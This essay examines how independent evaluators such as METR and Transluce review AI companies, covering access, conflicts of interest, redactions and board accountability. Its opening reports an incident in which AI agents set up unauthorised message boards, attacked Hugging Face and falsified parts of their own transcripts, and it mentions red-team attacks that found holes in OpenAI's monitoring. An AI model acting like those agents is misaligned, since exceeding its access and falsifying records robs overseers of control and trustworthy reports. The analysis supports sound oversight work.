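OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR also had a copy of the message board. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, METR could find the agents behind only three. METR warned in its draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

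OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. METR learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If METR had not tested the first set, it could have published a confident report that left out the falsification.

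The test worked because METR could compare two records of the same events. If it had received only the 285 transcripts, they might have looked like a full account. Reviewers should try to get a second record, preferably one that the company did not select. Even then, they can test completeness only within the agreed scope. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and the later attack on its own research cluster. METR could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself.

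Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material and sites that Iraq had declared, and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of that work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited, in buildings they did not inspect. The inspectors' findings about what Iraq showed them were largely correct.

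The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector helped by describing equipment and places that Iraq had not declared. The IAEA has since put more emphasis on checking that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. A model agreement from 1997 lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples in countries that accept it.

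There is no evidence that any AI company is hiding a programme like Iraq's. But an evaluator with scoped access is in a similar position to the inspectors of the 1980s, because the company decides what the evaluator can inspect. An evaluator with employee-like access can follow a lead into material the company did not offer.

### People and computers as a second record

Staff interviews are the easiest way to learn about missing material. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period METR was investigating. Staff also explained how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, which METR needed to know to judge what the transcripts might leave out. But interviewers can't learn what no employee has noticed, and for most of July nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what the agents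 were doing.

When a company is hiding something, such as an undisclosed test or a deleted file, a whistleblower who knows about it can tell reviewers what to ask for, much as the defector did in Iraq. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But reviewers can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and one person's claim still needs checking. An embedded evaluator who can read the relevant records is well placed to check it.

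Computing records are harder to fake than a memo, because training a large model takes many chips for weeks or months. A reviewer could add up the computing time of all the runs a company has disclosed and compare it with what its data centres used. The method is weaker for small experiments. If the disclosed runs accounted for 98% of the total, the other 2% could be idle machines or a secret project.

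These records can also show how many transcripts should exist. If the computing log lists 40,000 agents and the archive holds 30,000 transcripts, the reviewer knows to ask about the other 10,000. OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes Control Room, which the company introduced in November, as a way to track and stop AI workloads. If Control Room keeps a full list of jobs, evaluators should ask to see it. But that list would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack by itself, because the agents were running inside a test that OpenAI had started and knew about.

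## Can reviewers admitted by the company be independent?

A reviewer who has seen every record can still be too lenient toward the company that supplied them. An evaluator who lacks one kind of tie to the company, such as a fee or a friendship, can still have another, though critics usually point to only one. METR, for instance, takes no payment from Anthropic but can work inside the company only as long as Anthropic allows it.

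*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says independence depends on the whole arrangement, not just on the evaluator. It suggests asking who chooses the tasks and the scoring, who controls the money, computing and model access, how long the access lasts, and whether the evaluator can publish. For evaluators inside AI companies, the most important factors are money, equity, social and career ties, who picks the staff, who sets the question, and who can end the access.

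### Grading three arrangements

These grades are rough judgements based on published terms and policies.

| Part | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Good: no payment, though METR uses free model credits | Good: no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Poor: Anthropic pays directly |
| Equity | Good on paper: Anthropic's definition of independence rules out shares in the company | Unclear: the pilot's terms do not mention shares | Good on paper: the same definition applies |
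| Social and career ties | Mixed: METR promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove | Mixed: OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts | Poor: Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Who picks the staff | Unclear from the announced terms | Poor: OpenAI approves each person | Unclear from the announced terms |
| Who sets the question | Good: METR can follow leads outside a few excluded categories | Mixed: the two agreed a topic, and OpenAI decides on extra access | Unclear: the two have announced only broad areas of work |
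| Who can end the access | Poor: Anthropic | Poor: OpenAI | Poor: Anthropic |

Besides donations, METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. AI companies also give it free credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The credits are worth a lot, but METR has raised enough from donors that a company could not seriously harm it by withdrawing its credits.

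AVERI, Brundage's audit institute, is less strict about donors than METR. It has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may, but many such employees also own shares in their employer. METR's policy of refusing this money is easier to trust because nobody has to guess the donors' motives.

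Accenture is the least financially independent of the reviewers, and it has other business with Anthropic besides the evaluation contract. In December 2025, the two companies formed a group to sell services built on Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail that condition. It could lose the evaluation work over a harsh report, which could also damage the reputation of a product it sells.

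Transluce's weak point is staffing, because OpenAI could turn down the researcher most likely to find a problem. Even if it never does, Transluce might nominate people it expects OpenAI to accept. Transluce could publish how many nominees OpenAI rejected, as it has promised to do for access requests.

### Donors and former colleagues

Some evaluators are linked to AI companies through third parties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the links between AI companies, billionaires' charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He repeatedly found wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

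METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also funded research on the dangers of AI for many years, and may want tough evaluators more than he wants a higher share price. METR has many other donors, and none of them controls its access to Anthropic. This tie is therefore weaker than a direct fee, but the public could reasonably want to know about it.

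Career ties are closer. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. People with similar backgrounds may agree too readily about which risks matter, and so ask the same questions as the companies' own safety teams. That could make them too alarmed about some risks as easily as too relaxed about others.

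METR's conflict policy includes a sensible test in which staff write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. But METR still has to guess what an outsider would think, and Bak-Coleman doubts that the public would see the field as independent if it knew about all the connections.

### What AEF-1 requires

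AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

Under AEF-1, the company under review must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 mainly requires disclosure of conflicts, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can still comply by reporting it.

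The evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write them, according to the reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Professions often write their own first standards, and nobody else had produced one for this purpose. But the evaluators' role in writing the rules may help explain the gaps that *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies in them.

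The biggest gap comes from the word "simultaneously", which limits the employment question to jobs held during the assessment. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to that question. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that report's checklist does not mention his recent job. An evaluator could also give shares to a sister, and no specific question would cover it.

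METR disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. The talks are still troubling, because a company that is recruiting an evaluator can offer that person far more than it would pay the evaluator's employer. Medicine has a workable rule for similar cases. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a relevant company join the discussion of a treatment guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. METR could likewise let someone in job talks explain the data but not help decide what the data show.

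AEF-1 also does little about assessors' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could keep assessing OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a rival's investment could make Goodfire look biased against OpenAI, or give OpenAI an excuse to dismiss a bad result.

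No checklist can remove the evaluator's interest in being invited back. To reduce it, the Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that the company and evaluator agree on terms in advance, with access to anything the evaluator requests unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. These are good terms, but a company that dislikes the results can decline to renew them.

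### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest needs employees who are willing to talk. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The organisation was METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

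OpenAI says that after an investigation it dismissed three safety researchers for a "significant breach of trust", not for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. In an October 8 open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and others, they wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

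Both accounts could be partly true, since the three may have broken a written rule that staff had long interpreted loosely. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about safety and security measures before sharing it with outside researchers, and that sharing documents this way was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner also said the company had told him that a security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

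A company must be able to punish leaks, or it could hardly risk letting evaluators in. But an engineer who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will probably be careful around the next evaluator, even in an approved conversation. OpenAI could reduce that fear by putting in writing what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish honest mistakes. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but the letter's protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators.

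METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers during the Hugging Face investigation, before the dismissals. If evaluators published how many employees they approached on each visit and how many declined, readers could see whether employees became less willing to talk after the dismissals.

### Facebook's privacy assessor

Facebook is a longer-running example of a company hiring its own reviewer. In 2011, it agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection regulator, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval.

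In 2014, a personality quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it. The app's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook says it learned of this from journalists in December 2015. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the FTC. PwC's next report covered the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The public learned the scale of the problem in March 2018.

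PwC worked from a statement by Facebook's management describing the company's controls. It questioned staff, inspected documents and tested whether the controls operated as described. A control could work as described and still allow an app developer to pass on data, so PwC could have done its work honestly and still missed the problem. In 2013, PwC did notice one weakness, which was that it found only limited evidence that Facebook was checking whether certain partner companies followed its data policies. This finding did not appear in the FTC's public version of the report.

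The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the terms for the company's outside privacy assessor. The assessor must now gather facts and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management says. The FTC can also remove the assessor.

The Facebook case does not prove that the fee made PwC lenient, because the narrow question and the reliance on management's account could explain the failure on their own. Both would be just as dangerous for an unpaid evaluator. METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, depended mainly on scores and answers from Anthropic. Accenture is the closest match to PwC because the company it reviews chose and pays it, but no regulator has to approve Accenture.

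### Critical findings and scarce expertise

The best defense of the evaluators' independence is that they have published findings unwelcome to the companies. In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, as 春夏冬 reports. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Although Anthropic held a veto, the exchanges before publication led only to small changes in wording and a better method for one experiment. In November, METR added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

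METR has also been open about working under weak terms. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions and had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

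These examples make it hard to argue that METR simply approves whatever it sees. But the public can judge evaluators only by what they publish, so it would not know if an evaluator had dropped a question to avoid conflict with the company.

Another reply is that strict rules would exclude the people who know the most. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In December 2026, a ban covering the same period would reach back nearly to ChatGPT's release, so it would exclude almost everyone who has helped train a modern chatbot at a leading company. That is a good argument against a ban, but not against disclosure, which would burden evaluators very little.

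### Would other money help?

A pooled fund could pay evaluators without letting each company reward or punish the ones who assess it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. These bodies began in the 1860s, after a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim and local boiler owners formed an association to pay for inspections. Because the association paid, an owner who disliked a verdict could not simply stop paying the inspector.

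AI companies could still stop contributing to a voluntary fund if evaluators became too critical, so compulsory fees would be safer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the US, already collects such fees from public companies. Governments could also pay, and the UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders. But a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign competitors may not welcome critical findings about them either.

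METR shows the limits of changing how evaluators are funded, because it takes no money from the companies but still needs their permission to enter. A fund that paid evaluators would do more for independence if it also assigned them to companies, because a company could then no longer pick a friendly one. The company could still refuse to let anyone in unless a law required it to admit evaluators.

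### Signs of capture

Regulators and auditors are captured when they come to serve the interests of the organisations they are meant to check. Agreement with a company is only weak evidence of capture. Suppose a captured evaluator would endorse a company's main conclusion 95% of the time, and an independent one 80% of the time because the company is usually right. If a reader initially saw a 20% chance of capture, three endorsements in a row would raise that estimate to only about 30%, while a single rejection would lower it to about 6%. METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk each time, so its record so far is consistent with either capture or independence.

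A change in the evaluator's behaviour would be more revealing. Readers should worry if an evaluator's drafts became milder on points of substance after the company had seen them, or if it stopped objecting to redactions as they grew. They should also worry if staff who wrote favourable reviews kept taking jobs at the company, or if the evaluator was consistently gentler with its hosts than with companies that denied it access. Evaluators could make most of this visible by publishing the changes each company requested and where their own staff went next.

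The clearest evidence would come from giving the same records to a second evaluator with different funders and no hope of future access. If the second evaluator were consistently harsher, the first one's ties would be a likely explanation. Anthropic's plan to host several evaluators with employee-like access would allow part of this comparison, but they would all still want to be invited back.

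## Do the findings reach people who can act?

Evaluators can report a danger and confirm each other's findings, but only a company, a board or a government can respond, and they first have to hear about the danger and understand it. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's faster progress a week after finishing the work, but most of its best evidence stayed inside the company.

### From the evaluator's desk to a decision

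A company can prevent findings by refusing to have its model tested. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company can also narrow a review that has already started. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power. Anthropic therefore didn't hide a bad result, but nobody knows what METR would have found.

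| Step | Who can stop or slow the finding | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The company, by refusing material or ending the access | Nobody, though the evaluator can often publish the refusal |
| Company review of the draft | The company, by redacting; under some older terms, by vetoing publication | The evaluator, who must take out what the company is entitled to remove |
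| Publication | OpenAI can ask its evaluators for a delay | Nobody |
| Board or board committee | Managers, if the finding reaches the board only through them | Under the White House Accord, a board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem, but no law enforces this |
| Regulator or legislature | The company, by withholding evidence that officials have no legal right to demand | Usually nobody, because officials choose which warnings to pursue |
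| Investors and the public | The company, if it has redacted the details they need | Nobody |

Findings can also be slow to reach the public. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they improved about as much in those sixteen weeks as they previously would have in 32. The delay mattered mainly to outsiders, since Anthropic had its own figures all along. By the time outsiders received the early warning, the company may already have had better models.

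### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's table of redactions partly shows what is missing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

A decision-maker would most want to know about algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power, so estimates of it help show how much of the acceleration AI could have caused. Evidence about bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, helps show whether the acceleration will continue. The public can see that benchmark scores rose faster after October 2025, but can see much less of METR's evidence about what will happen next.

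METR says its table and the descriptions elsewhere in the assessment together cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it in a passage quoted by Brinsa.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing evidence had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research, Brinsa reports. This is a serious reason even for someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits. If Anthropic has found a much faster way to train models, publishing the evidence could speed up every competitor, including the careless ones.

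Anthropic itself decides what to redact, and a reader can't tell whether a cut protected a training method or spared the company embarrassment. METR can criticise the redactions, but it acknowledges that doing so could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He also thought Congress should see the full text, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

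### A request from Parliament

A British parliamentary committee was the first to ask Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland. He gave the company a week to supply the complete report or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

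On December 4, Anthropic refused to share the full report or the omitted material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told Byrne that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The letter gave the same reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked Anthropic to address them individually.

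Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request. In a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He said his committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

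The second request is harder to refuse, because White's letter gives reasons only for keeping the material from other developers. Anthropic has already shown the material to METR, so the company evidently trusts some outsiders to keep it confidential.

METR's staff work under enforceable contracts, but a Commons committee can publish what it receives, and parliamentary privilege protects it from being sued. In 2018, another committee ordered a businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, then published them. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a repeat, but it could reduce the risk by letting a few committee members and a technical adviser read the report at its London office without making copies. Illinois will let companies put similar limits on their auditors.

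The parliamentary committee can order people in Britain to produce papers, but Parliament has no reliable way to punish a refusal, and Anthropic's headquarters are in California. An American congressional committee would have much more power, because defying its subpoena can be a crime. The European Commission can also demand documents under the AI Act.

Even with the full report, Byrne's committee could not order Anthropic to slow down. It could question ministers and recommend a law, and by convention the government replies to a committee's recommendations within two months. A published reply would at least commit someone with power to a position. That would be useful only if the committee based its recommendations on more than METR's word.

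### What OpenAI's committee has to do

OpenAI's pilot with Transluce avoids this dispute because the agreement already names the Safety and Security Committee, which sits above management, as a recipient of the findings. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, including any about internal-only models, even if OpenAI redacts parts of the public report.

This may be the shortest route from an outside finding to a decision at any of the leading companies. The committee can hold back a release without first persuading a regulator.

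The published terms describe what the committee receives but not what it must do next. They set no deadline for reading the findings, and they don't require the committee to reply to Transluce, give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or tell the public that it has acted. Transluce can also bring the committee a dispute about access or redactions, but the terms don't require the committee to settle it.

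The White House Accord comes closest to creating a duty to act. OpenAI presented its pilots as meeting the Accord, so one could reasonably expect the Safety and Security Committee to make sure the company fixes what evaluators find. But the Accord doesn't specify how serious a problem must be before the company has to fix it, or how quickly. The charity's directors also have a general duty to its mission, which would make it hard to justify ignoring a grave warning but leaves them a lot of discretion over ordinary ones.

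Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's tests for deception misses a third of the cases in an unreleased model. The committee could require a better test before the next launch, or it could accept management's assurance that other tests catch those cases. Either decision might be sensible. The public would not learn of the finding or the decision, and Transluce might not learn of the decision either.

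Transluce's final report could also reach the committee too late. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, so if OpenAI launched a model over the new year, the committee would not yet have the report. Transluce could presumably raise urgent findings with the committee sooner, but the terms mention direct contact only for disagreements about the conditions of the work.

The committee could promise to answer each set of findings within, say, 30 days, and let Transluce publish the date of the answer and whether the committee had asked for changes. This small addition would help a good deal and would reveal no trade secrets. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight.

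### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have the access and legal powers that AI evaluators lack, so their failures show what can go wrong at the last step. Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

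Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of what its examiners had known. They had recorded many of the bank's weaknesses well before it failed:

- In November 2021, they issued six findings about liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. These covered its stress tests, its emergency funding plans and how it managed the risk.
- In May 2022, they issued three more, about ineffective oversight by the board, weak risk management and the internal audit department.
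- In August 2022, they lowered the bank's management rating and began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement requiring the bank to make improvements.
- In November 2022, they issued a finding about how the bank modelled its interest-rate risk. Examiners had noticed problems in this area in each of the previous two years without issuing a formal finding.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The memorandum was still unfinished after seven months. Examiners were planning to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

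Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors above all, but he also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. When they found problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An ordinary finding gave the bank time to write a plan and carry it out, and supervisors tended to gather more evidence before taking a tougher step. Some staff told the review that policy changes in the preceding years had put them under pressure to spare banks unnecessary work and to meet a higher burden of proof.

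A law Congress passed in 1991 forces regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low. It didn't help here because the bank's official capital ratios still looked healthy, since the rules let it leave out most of its bond losses.

The examiners had seen enough to justify firmer action, so better access was probably not what they needed most. The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself with the benefit of hindsight, however, and many banks with open findings never fail. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders similarly failed to act firmly enough when they traced a security alert to the ExploitGym agents but let the test continue.

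Unlike METR, bank examiners cannot publish their findings, partly because a frank public warning could start the bank run they want to prevent. Publishing METR's view of Anthropic carries no comparable danger and lets others press for action. But METR has no equivalent of the tougher steps that the examiners were too slow to take.

Barr suggested that supervisors consider requiring banks with poor governance to hold extra capital or liquidity until they fixed the problem. An AI company could apply the same principle by agreeing to hold a release after a serious outside finding until the board has answered it in writing, which would give management a reason to act quickly. The company and the evaluator would need to agree in advance on what counts as serious, or they would end up arguing about it while a release is on hold. Anthropic and METR already disagree about whether the July models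 had reached a threshold that Anthropic itself wrote.

### Findings that changed something

Some findings have led to changes, mostly to documents. In the best-supported example, Anthropic made a correction in 2025 after METR asked about training pressure on Claude's reasoning. Each step is on record, so METR's question clearly caused the correction.

Another revision followed METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published the updated review alongside its original, harsher one because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. It recommends that readers use the original review, which preserves its criticism of Anthropic's first version.

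METR very probably prompted those changes, although Anthropic's internal reviewers might have asked for some of them too. The effect on safety is less obvious. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and METR agreed that it posed very little risk of the kind in question. A better argument about a released model may improve the next risk report, but it doesn't protect anyone from that model.

The patches to OpenAI's monitoring system are a more practical result. METR and Redwood Research attacked the system as it stood on or before July 21 and found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The findings clearly led to the patches, since OpenAI could hardly have fixed vulnerabilities it did not know about, but it is uncertain whether the patches work. A second attack would settle that, and METR's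 preliminary agreement with OpenAI includes another test of the monitoring.

The most expensive change is also the hardest to attribute to METR's assessment. On November 30, less than four weeks after the assessment was published, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to projects that include alignment.

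There is little evidence that METR caused the delay. Amodei said that no specific safety or security incident had prompted it. In September, while METR was still doing its interviews, he had already called for the industry to slow down. According to White's letter, he did so because progress was accelerating. Anthropic could see that in its own data. METR's findings may have strengthened the case for the delay inside the company or made it easier to explain, but Anthropic might well have done the same without them.

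Criticism from AI safety advocates could have mattered as much, since it was mounting at the time, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors want, but it suggests that a company can announce a short delay for safety without its share price falling.

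*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will make that judgement itself. METR's six embedded staff should be able to see much of the evidence for it, and could ask the company to record which outside findings it considered before training began.

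## Can a nonprofit parent's board be held to account?

OpenAI's charity can overrule the company's management, but it is less clear who can correct the charity. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote against directors they dislike, sell their shares or sue, but a charity has no shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and its intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, have no vote. The directors also control a great deal of money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) attributes the ranking in its title to The New York Times.

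### Who can sue

Courts usually don't let members of the public sue a charity they think is neglecting its purpose. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend much of its money fighting people who simply disagreed with it. American states therefore leave most enforcement to their attorneys general.

| Who | What they can usually do | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Demand records, and sue over misused assets or directors who breach their duties | California and Delaware both have authority over the charity |
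| Fellow directors | Inspect the charity's records and, in some states, sue | Eleven people, nine of whom also sit on the company's board |
| Donors | Very little, unless they attached enforceable conditions to the gift | Elon Musk tried and lost |
| Private people with the attorney general's permission | In California, sue in the state's name | An advocacy group could ask |
| Everyone else | Complain to the attorney general | The intended beneficiaries |

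A nonprofit director who sues fellow directors may soon lose their seat. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that such a director can continue the case after leaving the board. That ruling concerned a California nonprofit. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so its directors could not be sure of the same protection.

A court that finds a breach can block a transaction, order directors to repay money, or remove them. These cases can take years. In 2020, New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, over its leaders' spending. In 2024, a jury found that its longtime head, Wayne LaPierre, had cost it $5.4 million, and a judge later barred him from paid work there for ten years. The attorney general also sought to dissolve the organisation, but the court refused.

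The Hershey case is closer to OpenAI's situation. In 2002, a charitable trust that controlled the chocolate company decided to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order against the sale within weeks, and the trustees dropped the plan. An attorney general can stop a charity's board quickly, but may do so for poor reasons. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor at the time and objected mainly that the sale would harm the local community. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that his intervention cost the trust, which supports a school for children in need, about $850 million.

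It would be far easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a deadline or left a seat empty than that releasing a particular AI model had failed to serve humanity. Judges would probably be much more reluctant to decide the second question, because they generally accept directors' honest and informed decisions, even ones that turn out badly. California can take disputes over its memorandum with OpenAI to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But only the charity and the California Attorney General are parties to it, so advocacy groups have no evident right to enforce it.

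### Musk v. Altman

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to charity, and wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reports. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this and sued because he couldn't control the company.

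The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The central question was whether Musk's early communications with Altman and Brockman had created a formal charitable trust and, if so, whether the two men had violated it. The jury did not decide that question because, on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune reports. Musk promised to appeal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*.

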